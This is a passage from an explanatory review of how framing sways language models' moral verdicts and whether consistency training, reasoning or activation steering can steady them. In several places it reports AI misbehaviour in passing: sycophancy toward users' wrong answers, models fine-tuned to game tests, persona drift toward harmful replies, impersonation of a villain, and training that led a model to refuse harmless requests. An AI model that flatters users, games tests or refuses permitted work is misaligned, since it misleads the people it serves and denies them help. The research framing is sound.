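Madur also found that reasoning brought the models closer together on the 21 disputed scenarios. The average number of agreeing pairs of models, out of ten possible pairs, rose from 5.4 to 6.7. Some increase was likely even if reasoning had no effect, because these scenarios were grouped together for the models' initial disagreement, and any random disagreement would tend to shrink on a second measurement. On the other 79, agreement started at 100%, so it could not rise, and it fell slightly. Over all 100 scenarios, reasoning made almost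 no difference to agreement. Agreement between models also doesn't show that their verdicts are steady, because five models could agree on every case and all change their verdicts with the wording.

The amount of reasoning in the experiment varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote an average of 33 reasoning tokens, about a sentence or two, while Qwen3.5 wrote 80 times as many. Gemini 3 Flash's reasoning could not be turned off entirely, so its comparison is between very little reasoning and slightly more. Claude hardly changed with 33 tokens of reasoning, but this does not show how it would behave with 3,000.

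Other evidence on moral scenarios also suggests that reasoning has a modest effect. Sauter and Schirmer turned reasoning off for their main experiment and found only marginal differences in context sensitivity when they turned it on.

### Reasoning and the answer format

If a model reasons through a case before answering, it should, in principle, be less affected by whether the prompt asks for the verdict or the explanation first. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested this on their sample of 1,200 texts with four reasoning models: o3-mini, Claude with extended thinking, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B. Changing the answer format flipped 19.4% of the verdicts.

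They conclude that reasoning did not improve stability. The reasoning models' rate of disagreement is high, but it is a little lower than that of the ordinary models, whose verdicts differed between structured formats on about 22% to 28% of the 100 unaltered texts in the sample. The figures are compatible with a modest benefit or with none, because they cover different sets of texts and the two groups contain different models. QwQ-32B, for example, is less than half the size of the Qwen model in the main experiment, and at 22.9% it was the least stable of the reasoning models.

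The researchers then examined 9,831 reasoning texts from the three models that disclose their reasoning. They used another language model to find passages where the model checked its conclusion, reconsidered its first leaning or weighed another interpretation. Such passages appeared in 45.8% of the texts. Verdicts matched across formats only 37.9% of the time when these passages appeared under all three formats, compared with 76.2% when they appeared under none.

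The most likely explanation is that ambiguous dilemmas cause both self-checking and flipped verdicts. Models tended to check themselves on the same dilemmas. In 85.2% of cases where one model did so, others did too. The link between checking and flipped verdicts therefore doesn't show that checking makes a verdict less stable. Testing whether checking helps would require varying it on the same dilemmas, for example by instructing the model to reconsider in half of the runs.

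There is also a reason why reasoning may fail to remove a framing effect. The wording can influence which considerations the model writes about first, and the verdict then follows from those considerations. Suppose a model's reasoning focuses on harm in 80% of runs under one framing and 40% under another, and otherwise focuses on consent. If reasoning about harm leads to "wrong" 95% of the time and reasoning about consent leads to it 10% of the time, the probability of "wrong" is

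0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 78%

under the first framing and

0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 44%

under the second. The verdict follows from the reasons in nearly every run, so each answer looks well considered, but the usual verdict has reversed. Longer reasoning would help only if it led the model to consider both harm and consent under either framing. No experiment discussed here has measured how often that happens.

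### Reasoning and the word "not"

The largest reported benefit of reasoning for moral verdicts is on questions phrased in the negative. Elkins and Chun found that reasoning reduced the gap between the highest and lowest endorsement rates of xAI's Grok 4.1 by 57%. Setting the temperature to zero did not produce a similar improvement, so removing random variation is not enough to get this benefit.

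Reasoning could plausibly help with negated proposals even if it does little to reduce sensitivity to a story's wording. To answer a proposal such as "He should not rob the store", a model has to work out that someone who opposes the robbery should agree with the proposal. It can get this wrong without being uncertain about the robbery, and writing out the steps may help it get the logic right. Reasoning may similarly reduce sensitivity to the order of options, since asking models to think step by step reduced position bias on multiple-choice questions outside ethics.

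The result comes from one pair of models and fourteen dilemmas, and other models may gain less. It also depends on counting the rejection of a prohibition as an endorsement of the act. If reasoning only made Grok better at choosing between "agree" and "disagree", its measured sensitivity would fall even though its opinion of the robbery was already steady. Reading the explanations from both versions would help show whether this happened.

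Even the best reasoning models had trouble with compound negatives such as "he should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store". This sentence is harder to interpret because disagreeing with it could mean that he should rob the store, that he may, or that he should save her some other way. The human coders also found that the agree-or-disagree count was least reliable for these sentences, so some of the remaining sensitivity may come from the scoring.

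## Training models to give consistent verdicts

Making a model larger or having it reason steadies some verdicts as a side effect. Developers can also aim for steadiness directly through consistency training, which rewards a model for responding similarly to versions of a prompt that should have the same answer. This usually makes the model less sensitive to the kind of variation it was trained on, but nearly all the evidence comes from factual and multiple-choice questions. Of the methods below, the only ones researchers have tested on moral dilemmas correct a model while it runs, without changing its weights.

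### What the training rewards

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, write the general objective as

L = E[d(f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂))]

Here x is a case, and τ₁ and τ₂ are two ways of presenting it. The function f returns what the developer wants to compare, such as the probabilities of the verdicts or the network's internal activations. d measures the distance between the two results, and E averages over many cases and pairs of presentations. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce L.

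Suppose a model answers "wrong" with probability 0.9 under one framing and 0.4 under another. If d is the squared difference between these probabilities, then d is 0.25. It falls to zero whenever the two probabilities are equal, whether both are 0.65, 0 or 1. Because L compares only versions of the same case, it rewards invariance but not responsiveness. Whether the trained model's verdicts make sense depends on the model it started from, the pairs it trained on and any other training the developer mixes in.

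### One training step on a quarrel

Most methods use the model's answer to one version of the prompt as the standard for the other versions. In bias-augmented consistency training, which Chua and colleagues introduced, the model first answers a clean prompt, which lacks the element that might distort its answer. The developer then trains it to give the same answer to a wrapped prompt, which contains that element.

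Suppose Anna takes her brother Ben's car without asking, to get to a job interview, making Ben late for work. The model answers "Anna is at fault" with probability 0.3 when Anna tells the story and 0.8 when Ben does. Neither account is an obvious standard for the verdict, so the developer writes a neutral one, which gives a probability of 0.7.

In each training step, the model first answers the neutral account. Suppose it answers "Anna is at fault". That answer becomes the target for both other accounts, and the loss for each is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the target. The loss is 1.20 for Anna's account and 0.22 for Ben's. The optimizer then changes the weights to reduce the loss, with a larger correction where p is further from 1. If one step raised the log-odds of the target by half of 1 − p, the probabilities would rise from 0.30 and 0.80 to 0.38 and 0.82, and the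 gap between the narrators would shrink from 50 points to 44.

In 30% of such cases, the neutral account produces the target "Ben is at fault", and the training step pushes the other way. Over many cases, the loss is lowest when the probability under either narrator is 0.7, the same as for the neutral account. Training this way removes the effect of the narrator but not the random disagreement between runs. Using the majority answer as the target would also make the model more decisive.

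The verdicts have to name the people, because training the model to repeat a label such as "the narrator is at fault" would teach it to blame Anna in her account and Ben in his. The accounts also have to contain the same relevant facts. If only Ben mentions that Anna knew about his shift, the model learns to give the same verdict whether or not she knew. Developers therefore have to choose which facts to hold constant, as experimenters do.

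Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, introduced a version that compares activations, the lists of numbers by which a model represents each token, and not the answers. Its loss is

ℓ = average over layers and tokens of ‖h(wrapped) − h₀(clean)‖²

where h is a token's activations in the model during training and h₀ its activations in the original model. The tokens have to correspond, so Irpan and colleagues compare only the stretch of identical text at the end of the two prompts. If a user adds a hint before a question, that stretch is the whole question. Anna's and Ben's accounts might share only the closing words, which leaves much less to compare. Output-based training doesn't have this limitation and is therefore easier to apply to stories with different narrators.

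### Resisting a user's wrong suggestion

Irpan and colleagues tested both methods on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning turned off, and on four of Google's smaller Gemma models. The wrapped prompts were multiple-choice questions in which the user expressed a preference for a wrong answer, and the clean prompts were the same questions without that preference. The training questions came from three collections. The test questions came from a fourth, MMLU, which covers general and academic knowledge, but the wrapped versions used the same kind of hint as in training. The table shows how often each model avoided the user's wrong answer.

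| Model | Before training | Output-based | Activation-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

Gemini gained only 3.2 points from output-based training, but it had less room to improve. The training eliminated about 23% of the cases in which Gemini chose the user's answer, compared with 25% to 36% for the Gemma models. Most of these choices therefore remained in every model, though some were mistakes the model would have made without the hint. Gemini's gain of 0.7 points from activation-based training could be due to chance. Its accuracy on questions without hints fell from 90.3% to 89.1% with output-based training and to 87.8% with activation-based training.

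Training may capture only part of the benefit of matching activations. When Irpan and colleagues copied the activations from the clean prompt into Gemma 2 2B's run on the wrapped one, the model avoided the user's answer 86% of the time. When they trained the model to produce those activations itself, it avoided the user's answer only 64% of the time.

Both methods have the advantage of taking their targets from the current model. Fine-tuning Gemini instead on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo lowered its accuracy without hints to 66.4% and made it follow wrong suggestions more often. If targets for moral verdicts also came from the current model, a developer who changed the model's guidelines would not have to rewrite old answers. But the targets would copy any fault in the model's current verdicts.

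Both methods made the models better at refusing dangerous requests that a user had disguised. Output-based training had the larger effect in Gemini, but it also led the model to refuse more harmless requests that looked dangerous. For this experiment, Irpan and colleagues kept only the cases in which the model had refused the undisguised request, so that the model would not learn to be consistently unsafe. Selecting cases this way works for dangerous requests because people largely agree on the right response, but there is no agreed answer to select by in a close moral dilemma.

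### Matching other parts of the network

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, June 2026) added two more targets. One method matches the model's attention weights so that a hint doesn't change how much the model draws on each part of the question. The other matches activations inside the small networks that process each token separately after the attention step.

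Matching attention and matching the token-level networks both did much better than output-based training on a held-out sycophancy test, averaged over five open models. Their bias scores, where lower is better, were 0.019 for attention and 0.19 for the token-level networks. On MMLU questions with added hints, the activation-based method of Irpan and colleagues did best.

Longer conversations reversed this result. The experimenters had a user reject Gemma 3 27B's answers up to 20 times, which makes the model write in an increasingly distressed tone. Output-based training nearly eliminated the distress, but all three methods that match internal states made it more frequent than in the untrained model. A user who keeps objecting to a moral verdict applies similar pressure, although this experiment measured the tone of the answers, not whether they changed. The experiment suggests that a method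 that works on single questions can still have the opposite effect over several turns.

Another of their tests comes closer to moral judgment. A prompt full of harmless biographical facts about a historical villain can lead a model to answer as that person, including on questions such as whether to eliminate political opponents. Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma 3 27B with facts about Hitler and then tested it on 44 figures, 43 of them new. Output-based training stopped the model from adopting any of these identities and preserved its good behavior with harmless figures. Matching the token-level networks also stopped the impersonation, but worsened the model's answers with harmless figures. The training did transfer to new prompts, but the questions had obvious right answers.

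### Many phrasings of one task

A hint is easy to add and remove, but two versions of a dilemma can also differ in wording throughout. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis from July 2026, compares ways of training on many phrasings of the same task. It covers four models from two families, using ordinary language tasks such as deciding whether one text follows from another. None of the tasks involves a moral verdict.

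On average, 54% of the variation in a model's performance on a single example came from the interaction between phrasing and example. A phrasing that helped with one example hurt with another, so a developer can't solve the problem by always using the best phrasing.

Training on several phrasings at once can push the same weight in opposite directions. This happened for 57% of the weights, and averaging the changes canceled about a fifth of their total size. Suppose three phrasings would change one weight by +3, +2 and −2. The ordinary average is +1. The thesis instead uses a method from research on merging models. It averages only the changes in the majority direction, which here gives +2.5. Both variants of the method first discard some of the changes, either the smallest or a random selection. In models that had all their weights trained, this nearly halved the variation on individual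 examples with little loss of accuracy.

The thesis also tested a method that directly penalizes differences between a model's answers to different phrasings. Its objective was the closest to the one at the start of this section, but it produced only shallow stability, because its gains did not carry over from the training data to other data. The merging method did better, but in these tasks all the phrasings train the model towards one known correct answer, which a close dilemma doesn't have.

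### Moral dilemmas and other choices between values

*Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) addresses value-laden decisions directly. Its benchmark has 24,070 cases, of which 1,156 are moral dilemmas. The others involve Supreme Court rulings, medical triage and conflicts between a person's roles, such as judge and friend.

They reframed the cases in three ways, each time working against the option the model had originally chosen. The first emphasized a particular value, so that "a post with harmful ideology" might become "a contested idea raising an open debate". The second stressed the short-term effects of one option and the long-term effects of the other. The third described one option more vividly. The table shows how many verdicts on the moral dilemmas flipped, followed by the rate for a plain paraphrase.

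| Model | Emphasis on a value | Emphasis on time | Vivid description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.0% / 14.3% | 11.5% / 15.5% | 12.9% / 12.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 33.4% / 12.4% | 9.9% / 13.2% | 9.6% / 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.6% / 13.1% | 26.1% / 13.3% | 12.5% / 9.2% |

Emphasizing a value was the only reframing that flipped clearly more verdicts than a paraphrase did in all three models. But some of these flips may be reasonable, because the reframing can change the facts. In one original dilemma, sacrificing a child "could prevent a future disaster that might extinguish human civilization". In the reframed version, the disaster is certain and the sacrifice is "the one action that will prevent it". The original also presents the sacrifice as certain to work, but it leaves open other ways to prevent the disaster. Hwang and colleagues print this pair as an example with a perfect quality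 score, and preserving the facts is one of the criteria for that score.

Their remedy, VALIGN, acts while the model processes a prompt. An instruction in the system message asks the model to step back from how the situation is presented and let its core values guide it. The method then changes the activations of the last token, about two-thirds of the way through the network:

h* = h + αw

h′ = h* − Σᵢ (h* · vᵢ)vᵢ

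h is the original list of activations, and w is a direction taken from the model's activations when someone asks it which values it uses to make decisions. α sets how strongly to push in that direction. Each vᵢ is a direction in which emphasis on time or vividness typically moves the activations, and the second line removes the part of h* that lies along it. If h* were (3, 4) and the only such direction were (1, 0), the result would be (0, 4).

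The next table shows flip rates averaged over all four kinds of case. The middle column gives the rates when the system message includes a general instruction to rely on values and the activations are unchanged.

| Model | No remedy | Instruction only | VALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.6% | 20.8% | 13.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 21.9% | 21.0% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.3% | 22.0% | 21.1% |

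VALIGN more than halved Llama's flips. In Qwen, however, the instruction alone reduced flips almost as much, so changing the activations added little. These averages also don't show how much of the improvement was on the moral dilemmas, which are a small part of the benchmark.

The removal step seems to work mainly on the framings used to build it. Without that step, Llama's flip rate under emphasis on time rose from 13.3% to 45.6%, above the 30.2% it had with no remedy. Under emphasis on a value, which was not used to find the directions, omitting the step made almost no difference. A framing that moves the activations in a different direction might therefore still change the model's verdicts.

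Hwang and colleagues also report that telling a model to be objective raised overall flip rates to between 51% and 53%. Random guessing would produce about the same rates, so the instruction may have changed the model's answers altogether rather than made them more sensitive to framing. Asking for reasoning first also increased flips, although Elkins and Chun found that it led to an improvement in Grok. But Hwang and colleagues cut the reasoning off at 150 tokens, which may have been too few for the model to reach a conclusion.

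Models that flipped less often did not always make better choices. The role conflicts have a reference answer based on which obligation is stronger. When the framing emphasized a value, the remedy lowered Mistral's agreement with that answer from 60.9% to 42.1% of cases. Llama's agreement fell by 5 to 14 percentage points, depending on the framing, while Qwen's rose by 1 to 17. All three models improved on the triage cases. Hwang and colleagues suggest that pushing a model towards its own stated values may conflict with a task that requires it to weigh obligations. This explanation is plausible, and such a conflict would be a serious problem for a method meant to improve moral judgment.

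Sauter and Schirmer applied a related technique, activation steering, to moral dilemmas. They added a direction to a model's activations to make the model more or less sensitive to context. This could let a developer set the sensitivity separately for each use, but turning it down might weaken the model's response to good reasons as well as to distractions.

### Ignoring the right things along with the wrong ones

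Most tests of consistency training use only hints that point to a wrong answer, so a model can pass by ignoring every hint. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) therefore also tests hints that point to the right answer. The researchers trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with four methods on the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions. Three methods match outputs, activations or attention, and the fourth uses reinforcement learning to make the model choose the suggested answer equally often with and without the hint.

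All four methods reduced the influence of wrong hints, but they reduced the influence of correct hints about as much. On questions that a model got wrong without a hint, the reduction for correct hints ranged from 2 percentage points smaller to 7 points larger than the reduction for wrong ones. The reductions also depended on where the hint appeared. Every training hint came before the question. When the experimenters moved the hint to the end of the prompt, matching activations or attention removed less than a tenth of the influence of wrong hints, and output-based training made Llama slightly worse than before training. The main exception was reinforcement learning on Llama, where the reduction depended much less on position.

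Following fewer correct hints was less clearly a failure. The hints, such as "I believe the answer is B", gave no reasons. A model that doesn't know the answer has little basis for telling a correct hint from a wrong one, and before training the models followed both kinds on more than half of these questions. The training removed some lucky correct answers along with the errors. In ordinary use, however, a user's opinion is often some evidence, and a model that gives it no weight will miss corrections.

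For moral verdicts, the main concern is that consistency training could make a model ignore relevant facts, such as a narrator's confession. The experiment didn't test this, but it does show that such training can reduce the influence of one kind of sentence without teaching the model when that kind of sentence matters. If most of a model's training pairs treated narrators' comments about themselves as noise, the model might learn to disregard confessions too.

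As in the tests of option order, a model can also seem consistent because it favours one answer. After reinforcement learning, Gemma answered "D" to 54% of the questions without a hint, which made it seem to resist hints towards A, B or C. A model could similarly learn to give the moral verdict "no one is at fault" whenever a story was complicated, which would lower its flip rate but make its advice worse.

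Better training data only partly solved these problems. When Gupta and colleagues varied the position of the hint during training, the effect extended to hints at the end of the prompt, but for Llama it halved for hints at the beginning. They also built the targets from the correct answers, so that training no longer taught the model to reject correct hints. This mostly weakened the effect for both wrong and correct hints. They cite a more promising experiment by Qian Wang and others, who used reinforcement learning with hints that were correct half the time and rewarded only correct answers. Those models still did well when the hint was correct.

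A developer could try the same with moral cases by training on two kinds of pairs. In the first, both accounts describe the same events, as Anna's and Ben's do, and should get the same verdict. In the second, the accounts differ in a fact that matters, such as whether Ben had agreed to lend the car, and should get different verdicts. The second kind needs verdicts that nearly everyone accepts, which exist for obvious cases but not for close ones. What the model learned from the obvious cases might not carry over to the close ones, so the developer would need to test it with facts and framings that were absent from training.

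After training with any of the four methods, hints also still reached the answer by the same route, though with less effect. Gupta and colleagues traced this route to a few attention heads, the units that carry out attention. Resetting these heads to their state without a hint corrected 60% to 91% of the hint-caused errors that remained after training. Further fine-tuning on harmless instructions made the trained models follow hints more often, but the original models also became more susceptible, so this was not clearly a relapse. The models were small and gave one-letter answers, and larger models that reason before answering might respond differently.

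### Agreeing on a bad answer

Consistency training can also strengthen a fault. Africa and Mani fine-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to misbehave in one of four ways, then applied seven kinds of consistency training to the resulting 108 models. The training usually made models less likely to game a test instead of doing the task, and less likely to give harmful advice on many subjects after learning to give it on one. It had little effect on reliance on misleading patterns in the data. It usually made sycophancy worse. Depending on the method, sycophancy declined in only 12% to 42% of runs, where 50% would mean no systematic effect.

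They explain how this can happen with methods that generate several answers and train the model on the one with the highest score, such as the one it is most confident about. Suppose two models each give a biased answer 60% of the time. In the first, biased answers always score higher, so the top-scoring answer of three is biased unless all three are unbiased, and the rate rises to 1 − 0.4³ = 94%. In the second, biased answers always score lower, so the top-scoring answer is biased only when all three are, and the rate falls to 0.6³ = 22%.

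But much of the improvement in the less stable faults came simply from fine-tuning the models on their own answers, without selecting among them. Similarly, Gupta and colleagues found that training Gemma on its own answers to questions without hints achieved two-thirds of the reduction that output-based consistency training did. Anyone who credits consistency training with an improvement therefore needs to compare it with simply fine-tuning the model on its own answers.

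The increase in sycophancy seems to contradict the results of Irpan and colleagues, but the models behaved differently before training. Gemini mostly answered correctly when the user made no suggestion, so its own answers were good targets. Africa and Mani started with models they had deliberately made sycophantic, and five of their seven methods did not pair a clean prompt with a wrapped one. They also measured sycophancy only on arithmetic, by checking whether a model confirmed a user's wrong value for the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Neither experiment shows directly how the training would affect verdicts on a dispute between two people.

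Africa and Mani expect consistency training to suppress faults that vary between versions of a prompt and to reinforce faults that stay the same, and this mechanism still applies to moral verdicts. Cheung and colleagues found two biases, a tendency to answer "no" and a preference for inaction. The tendency to answer "no" makes a model contradict itself, so training on pairs of opposite questions would penalize it. A steady preference for inaction creates no inconsistency for the training to correct, and the preference would become stronger if the training also made the model more decisive.

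Using the majority verdict as the target has the same weakness. Suppose a model is given a case in five wordings and answers "permissible" to three and "wrong" to two. Training towards the majority would reduce the flip rate to zero by making all five answers "permissible", even if only the other two wordings had led the model to take into account the victim's lack of consent.

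## Is there a stable judgment underneath, and what would show it

Consistency training can make a model give the same verdict under every wording, but that wouldn't show whether the training created a settled judgment or the model already had one that some wordings obscured. Libert and colleagues describe two hypotheses about this and think the behavior of their nine agents is compatible with either.

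### Two hypotheses

According to the latent-policy hypothesis, a model has a stable underlying mapping from situations to verdicts, and framing introduces errors into its answers. These errors could arise because the model's training goals conflict, its training does not carry over to unfamiliar situations, or it reasons poorly about morality. According to the no-latent-policy hypothesis, no such mapping exists. A model predicts text from text, so the wording helps determine every verdict, and an inconsistent verdict is not a departure from a truer judgment.

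Libert and colleagues argue that if a model has a latent policy, developers can match the training to the failure. A model whose verdicts change with paraphrasing needs training on paraphrases, while one that responds erratically as the harm grows needs training that ties its response to the stakes. If the model has no latent policy, Libert and colleagues consider training on outputs "insufficient in principle". Developers could then only restrict where they use the model, add safeguards around it and supervise it.

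This last conclusion is too strong, because training could give a model a stable policy even if it has none to uncover. A pretrained model likewise has no settled habit of answering questions until post-training creates one. Training would be futile only if the new policy also broke down whenever someone used an unfamiliar kind of wording, and experiments can test that.

The hypotheses need a sharper form first. For case c under framing f, we can divide the log-odds of the verdict "wrong" into three parts:

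ℓ(c, f) = a(c) + b(f) + e(c, f)

Here a(c) depends only on the case, b(f) is the framing's general shift towards one verdict, and e(c, f) is the extra effect of that framing on that particular case. An experimenter can always calculate a(c) by averaging over framings, so the average alone does not show that a stable judgment exists. If one does, a(c) should also predict verdicts under framings that were not part of the average.

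If a and e vary equally from case to case, the log-odds under two framings correlate at only 0.5, but averages over two separate sets of ten framings correlate at 1 / (1 + 1/10) ≈ 0.91. If there is no latent policy, averaging over more paraphrases should do little to help predict verdicts under a different kind of framing, such as a change of narrator.

In its extreme form, the no-latent-policy hypothesis looks wrong, because when Li and colleagues put either a cat or a cup in obvious danger, models mostly chose the one in danger. The realistic disagreement is about close cases, where a(c) is near zero and the other two terms can decide the verdict. A model could also have a latent policy on fraud but none on data privacy.

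### The argument from text prediction

A model has to be sensitive to wording to predict text well. If forum readers judge a confident narrator more harshly than a doubtful one, a model that ignored the narrator's tone would predict their replies less accurately. Pretraining therefore encourages a sensitivity to wording that looks like a fault when the model later gives advice.

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) looked for effects of this training in tasks where the likelihood of a text should not matter. One task was to decode a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet. GPT-4 was right 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. It also did worse on rare versions of a task. It could decode a shift of 13 places, which is common on the internet, but with a shift of 12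 it turned "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" into "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

It is uncertain how far this applies to moral verdicts, because the cipher has a right answer, whereas framing can move a model between two defensible verdicts. McCoy and colleagues also left post-training out of their analysis, reasoning that next-word prediction makes up much more of training and so probably does more to shape the model. That reasoning has weakened as developers have expanded reinforcement learning.

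A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. On the cipher, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. Both figures were much better than GPT-4's, but the gap between them was wider, at 45 percentage points compared with 38. o1 had far less trouble with rare versions of tasks, and was clearly less accurate on them than on common versions only when the experimenters made the tasks harder.

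Sensitivity that comes from text prediction can therefore survive a new kind of training, but some of it can shrink a great deal. The argument is a good reason to expect that wording will always have some effect, but not that the effect will be large.

### The argument from role-play

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a language model as a simulator that can play many characters and does not commit to one in advance. The paper compares this to a game of twenty questions in which a person asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. After the person gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the person regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits, because it never chose one at the start.

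Moral verdicts might work the same way. An angry forum post might lead the model to play a blunt character, and a neutral account might lead it to play a cautious one, without the model having any underlying judgment of its own. Shanahan and colleagues write that for such systems "it is role-play all the way down".

However, they were mainly discussing pretrained models, before reinforcement learning. They also point out that a chatbot could easily avoid the problem in the game by writing down its object where the player can't see it. A model with a reasoning mode can do the same with a verdict, but it could still write down a different one in the next conversation.

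*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model learns many characters in pretraining, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If this is right, the Assistant's judgments could be the model's stable underlying judgments, provided the model stays in character.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, tested how stable the default assistant character is in three open models. They instructed each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and found the main direction in which its activations differed between roles, with the default assistant close to one end. They conclude that post-training moves a model towards this character but holds it there only loosely. Models drifted away when users pressed them to reflect on their own workings or were emotionally vulnerable, and the drift predicted harmful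 or bizarre replies. Keeping activations within a normal range along this direction made such replies less common without reducing the models' capabilities.

People who ask for moral advice are often upset, so this kind of drift could change verdicts, but Lu and colleagues did not test that. Even a model with a steady character could give inconsistent verdicts, since a person's judgments can change with the framing too.

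### The argument from unlimited framings

If a story has 20 words or phrases that each have three interchangeable versions, there are 3²⁰ ways to tell it, or about 3.5 billion. No developer can train a model on all of them, but that isn't necessary, just as a model doesn't need to be trained on every sentence to process new ones.

The argument is more convincing when applied to kinds of framing. A developer may train a model on paraphrases and different narrators, and a user might then tell the story as a court transcript, a song or a text message in dialect. Experiments would have to show whether training on some kinds of framing also makes the model's judgments consistent under others.

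Someone can also search for a wording that produces the verdict they want. If each new framing independently had a 1% chance of reversing the verdict, a person who tried 500 would succeed more than 99% of the time, but only one in a hundred ordinary users who asked once would see a reversal. Finding a reversal through a long search therefore doesn't show that reversals are common in ordinary use.

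### The case that training can fix it

The optimistic case starts from evidence that trained invariance sometimes carries over to new material. Irpan and colleagues' models resisted a user's wrong suggestions on new questions, and after Gautam and colleagues trained a model not to impersonate one historical villain, it stopped impersonating others. But the new prompts closely resembled those in training, so the results are weaker evidence about unfamiliar kinds of framing.

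Later training can also outweigh what a model learned in pretraining. Models learn to refuse requests that a pretrained model would continue, and o1 became much better at rare tasks. These examples show only that such training is possible. Developers would still have to choose to train for steady moral verdicts, and do so without making the model ignore good reasons.

Even if training never removes a model's dependence on wording, the effect may still be small. If a change of wording adds 0.1 to the log-odds of "wrong", it raises a 50% probability to about 52.5% and a 90% probability to about 90.9%. The wording would affect every answer, but it would reverse the more likely verdict only when the two verdicts were almost equally likely.

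The arguments that framing sensitivity is a fundamental problem support the prediction that it will never reach zero, but they don't establish that it will stay large. The optimistic arguments show only that it could become small. Five kinds of test could narrow down how much will remain.

### Training on some kinds of framing and testing on others

An experimenter could train a model to give matching verdicts when the options change order, the labels change or someone paraphrases the story. The experimenter would then test it on framings left out of training: a new narrator, questions with "should not" and a different answer format. Suppose each kind of framing flips 20% of verdicts before training, and training lowers the rate to 5% for the trained kinds. If the rate for the untrained kinds falls to 7%, most of the benefit has carried over. If it falls only to 19%, the model has become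 more consistent almost entirely on the kinds of framing it was trained on.

Gupta and colleagues ran a version of this test on factual questions. They trained models to resist a user's suggested answer, then tested them on five other types of hint, such as a planted earlier answer and a distracting argument. The training helped less with these than with the type it targeted. Reinforcement learning carried over best to the new types, while output-based training had almost no effect on them in Llama. These results somewhat favor the pessimistic view, although the models were small and saw only one type of hint in training. A moral version of the test should include several types of hint.

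Even if training made a model's judgments fully consistent across framings, it might have created those judgments rather than uncovered them. To find out, an experimenter could train several copies of the same model, each with different kinds of framing and a different reference wording. If the model already had a stable judgment, the copies should agree on close cases, both with one another and with the original model's average verdict over many framings. If the training created the judgments, each copy might be consistent but disagree with the others. For example, one might always blame Anna for taking the car, and another might always blame Ben.

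The copies might agree only because they share a crude habit, such as answering "no". The experimenter would have to reverse the questions and rule out such habits before crediting the model with a judgment.

### Training different architectures on the same material

Vicentino's comparison of two small models shows that experimenters can train different architectures on the same text. To test moral judgment this way, they would need to use models large enough to understand the cases, give them all the same post-training, and train each architecture several times.

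Training two models for the same number of steps does not guarantee a fair comparison either. Vicentino's left-to-right model did best on new text after 14,000 of its 20,000 steps and then got slightly worse, while the diffusion model was still improving at the end. Comparing each model at its best point would be fairer.

If both models learned a stable judgment from their training text, their average verdicts over many framings should be similar, even if different framings shift their verdicts. If they mainly learned associations between wordings and verdicts, the same wordings should tend to flip both models' verdicts. Suppose each model's verdict on a case flips under three of ten wordings. If the flips are unrelated, the two sets of three will share 0.9 wordings on average, so sharing all three across many cases would point to a common cause in the training text.

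Reversals shared by both models would still be ambiguous if the rewordings that caused them implied different facts. If both models were equally sensitive to wording, that would not show that every architecture must be. A diffusion model also learns by predicting missing words, so the comparison can rule out left-to-right writing as the sole cause of the sensitivity, but not text prediction.

### Looking for the verdict inside the model

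If a model has a stable judgment, some pattern in its activations should stay the same when a rewording flips its verdict. Researchers look for such patterns with a probe, a simple formula trained to predict something from the activations.

*Causal Tongue-Tie*, a paper about questions of cause and effect, offers a useful template. In *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a model counts as encoding an answer only if it passes three checks. A probe has to recover the answer that the evidence supports, and it has to give the opposite answer when a minimal edit reverses the causal direction. Two control probes, one of which reads a random direction, have to do no better than chance. The gap between what the model encodes and what it says is then

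Δ = accuracy of the probe − accuracy of the yes-or-no answer

If the probe is right 85% of the time and the model's answers are right 60%, the difference in accuracy, Δ, is 0.25. Close moral cases have no agreed answer, so an experimenter would instead count how often the probe's reading stays the same when the model's verdict flips.

A probe's reading may stay constant when the narrator changes only because the probe detects a fact that both versions of the story share, such as that someone died. The experimenter therefore also has to alter the pattern the probe detects and see whether the model's verdict changes. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that when models wrote out answers, a baseline using ten features of the visible text did as well as the probes or better. A probe may thus appear to reveal hidden knowledge that anyone could get by reading the answer.

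The most extensive causal evidence on moral verdicts comes from *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026), which tested 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on 227 pairs of short phrases. One pair was "Comforting a crying child at the playground" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground". Other pairs involved manners, prudence, taste or evidence, and some did not judge anyone's conduct. Each phrase ended in either "is morally" or "is", and the researchers recorded which next words each model gave a high probability.

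They then ran the worse phrase but copied in the output of one attention head from the better phrase. The effect of the head is how far this moves the answer. To compare pairs, they divided each head's effect by the total for all heads:

share of head h = |effect of h| / Σ |effects of all heads|

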